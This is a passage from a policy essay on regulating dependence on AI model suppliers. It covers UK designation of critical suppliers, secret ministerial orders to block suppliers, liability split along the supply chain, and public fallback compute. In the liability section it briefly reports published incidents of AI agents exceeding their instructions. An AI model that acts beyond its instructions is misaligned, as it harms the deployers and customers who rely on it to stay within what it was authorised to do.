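The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers. Their management bodies must approve the measures. NIS2 therefore gives many industries outside finance something like the requirement for a named accountable person, but it has no equivalent of DORA's list of critical providers.

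Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* explains that regulators could designate a supplier if an incident affecting its systems could disrupt essential or digital services and significantly affect the economy or daily life. They would also have to consider whether customers could realistically buy the service elsewhere. The government's main example is the June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a laboratory company. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations at London hospitals, and health regulators had no power to impose security duties on the company beforehand.

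The argument for designating laboratories applies equally well to AI suppliers, but the bill covers only direct suppliers to regulated companies. A regulator could designate the software firm that sold a hospital its agent, but the hospital's use of the agent would not let it designate the developer whose model the firm uses. The regulator might be able to designate a developer that sells its model to a cloud provider, since British law already regulates cloud services. DORA is broader because it counts reliance through subcontractors.

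The duties, which will concern cybersecurity, are also undecided, and ministers plan to set them in later regulations. A hospital could benefit if a designated developer had better defences and reported incidents early. The duties would help it little if the developer retired a model or obeyed a foreign government, because neither is an attack or a breakdown. An agent's own failures may fall within the reporting rules. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister states that essential services must report incidents above the threshold whatever the cause, including failures of machine learning systems.

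Later proposed amendments would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, restrict use of its products, or disable and remove them, according to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026). The minister would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. The government argues that it could then act before a threat materialises. But a hospital that received such an order about its agent would need a substitute as urgently as Fable 5's customers did, and secrecy would make it hard for other hospitals to prepare. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

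An October clause comes closer to supervising developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This could fill the gap left by financial supervision, since it would apply whether or not a developer's customers are banks. A British inspector would still need the company's cooperation, and perhaps the American government's, to examine a developer in California.

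### Liability along the chain

Courts could also give companies a reason to keep control of their agents by making them pay for the harm the agents cause. They could split the cost among the companies in the supply chain, in line with the division of responsibility that Reed and colleagues propose. Suppose the software firm in the earlier invented example had promised to stop a faulty agent within minutes but took an hour. It might have to pay the £144,000 that its delay added to the loss, while the bank paid the rest, so both would have a reason to act faster.

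Dividing the loss is harder if no single company caused it. Reed and colleagues note that some risks arise only when technology from several suppliers works together. The developer's model and the software firm's program might each work as described but together pay refunds twice.

A simpler rule would be strict liability, under which the deployer pays whether or not it was at fault. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) treat strict liability as an open question, but warn that it would discourage companies from using agents unless the companies could manage and insure the risk. Their remedy is a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person and allows the agent's authority to act to be revoked. They designed the system they recommend, so their view that economies need something like it deserves some caution.

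Without strict liability, a case may depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues argue that this is a weakness, because the law generally holds people responsible for an agent or a machine only if they could have foreseen and prevented the problem. Blycha and colleagues reply that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. Since published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer can't use their unpredictability as an excuse. This seems right for an ordinary harm such as a wrong refund, but it is less convincing for a harm that nobody has seen before.

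A Canadian tribunal has already taken a strict view of a simpler system, a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Liability would help most when an agent acts wrongly or an update is faulty, because somebody could have prevented the harm. It would do little when the developer is insolvent and may have no money to pay, or when the developer obeys a lawful order and has probably done nothing wrong. Compensation also arrives long after the bank's customers needed their refunds.

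### Public or shared fallback capacity

If every substitute belongs to a few foreign companies, a country could build one of its own. In September 2026 British technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in "sovereign" AI, warning that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The government has its own £1.1 billion plan (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*). DIGIT reports that participants at a roundtable hosted by Lord Clement-Jones wanted to make sure nobody outside Britain could switch off its critical AI systems, rather than to make the country self-sufficient.

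A fallback for emergencies could cost far less than a national rival to OpenAI. *Navigating AI sovereignty*, from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, recommends connecting open models with publicly funded computers. At the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the invented bank would spend $36 a day on the urgent 12% of its disputes. Reserving that capacity all year would cost about $13,000, or $2.6 million for 200 similar banks. Disputes arrive mostly in working hours, so the banks might need three times as much capacity, but it would still be affordable.

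Besides the cost of the machines, each bank would still have to pay to test its agent on the shared model. Banks that trusted the public fallback might skip those tests. If they all moved to one open model, they would also share its mistakes. The government would have to decide in advance whether a hospital's referrals should take priority over a bank's refunds.

Another, broader argument against favouring national suppliers comes from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) warns that the EU's push for technological sovereignty may treat a supplier's nationality as a substitute for trust. techUK estimates that shutting Britain out could cost its economy up to £22.34 billion over five years. That figure is an upper estimate, and techUK's members want access to the European market. It also concerns closing a market to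 foreign suppliers, and a country can keep a public fallback without doing that.

### More choice of suppliers

techUK would rather make it easier for firms to choose and change suppliers. In November 2026 it launched a paper on AI and cloud services in British finance, which argues that sovereignty comes from "capability, control and choice" at a proportionate cost, and that firms don't need to own all their technology. Its launch event, described in techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), asked how firms can keep serving customers if a supplier changes its terms, retires a model or has an outage.

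Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that the recommendations include contract terms for withdrawing a model and more consistent checks on suppliers. At present, each bank may put a small software firm through its own long assessment. If several banks could rely on the same evidence, more small firms could afford to sell to them, and the invented bank would have more agents to choose from. techUK also wants public buyers to favour systems that work together, according to MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026).

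The British government largely agrees. The Treasury's July 2026 plan for AI in finance calls for a more diverse technology base and appropriate scrutiny of critical outside suppliers, without protectionism, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

Sellers would benefit from this approach too. techUK represents technology companies, and MariaDB, which sponsored the launch, sells database software. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since a customer that can leave easily is also better placed to demand a stop and a notice period. The weakness is that a choice of sellers may not give customers a choice of models, as Zhang also warns in the foreword to the DFSA paper.

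Shared evidence about suppliers would therefore be much more useful if it named the developer and model behind each product and reported how well the product worked on a substitute model. Even then, a wider choice would help the invented bank mainly with switch-over control.
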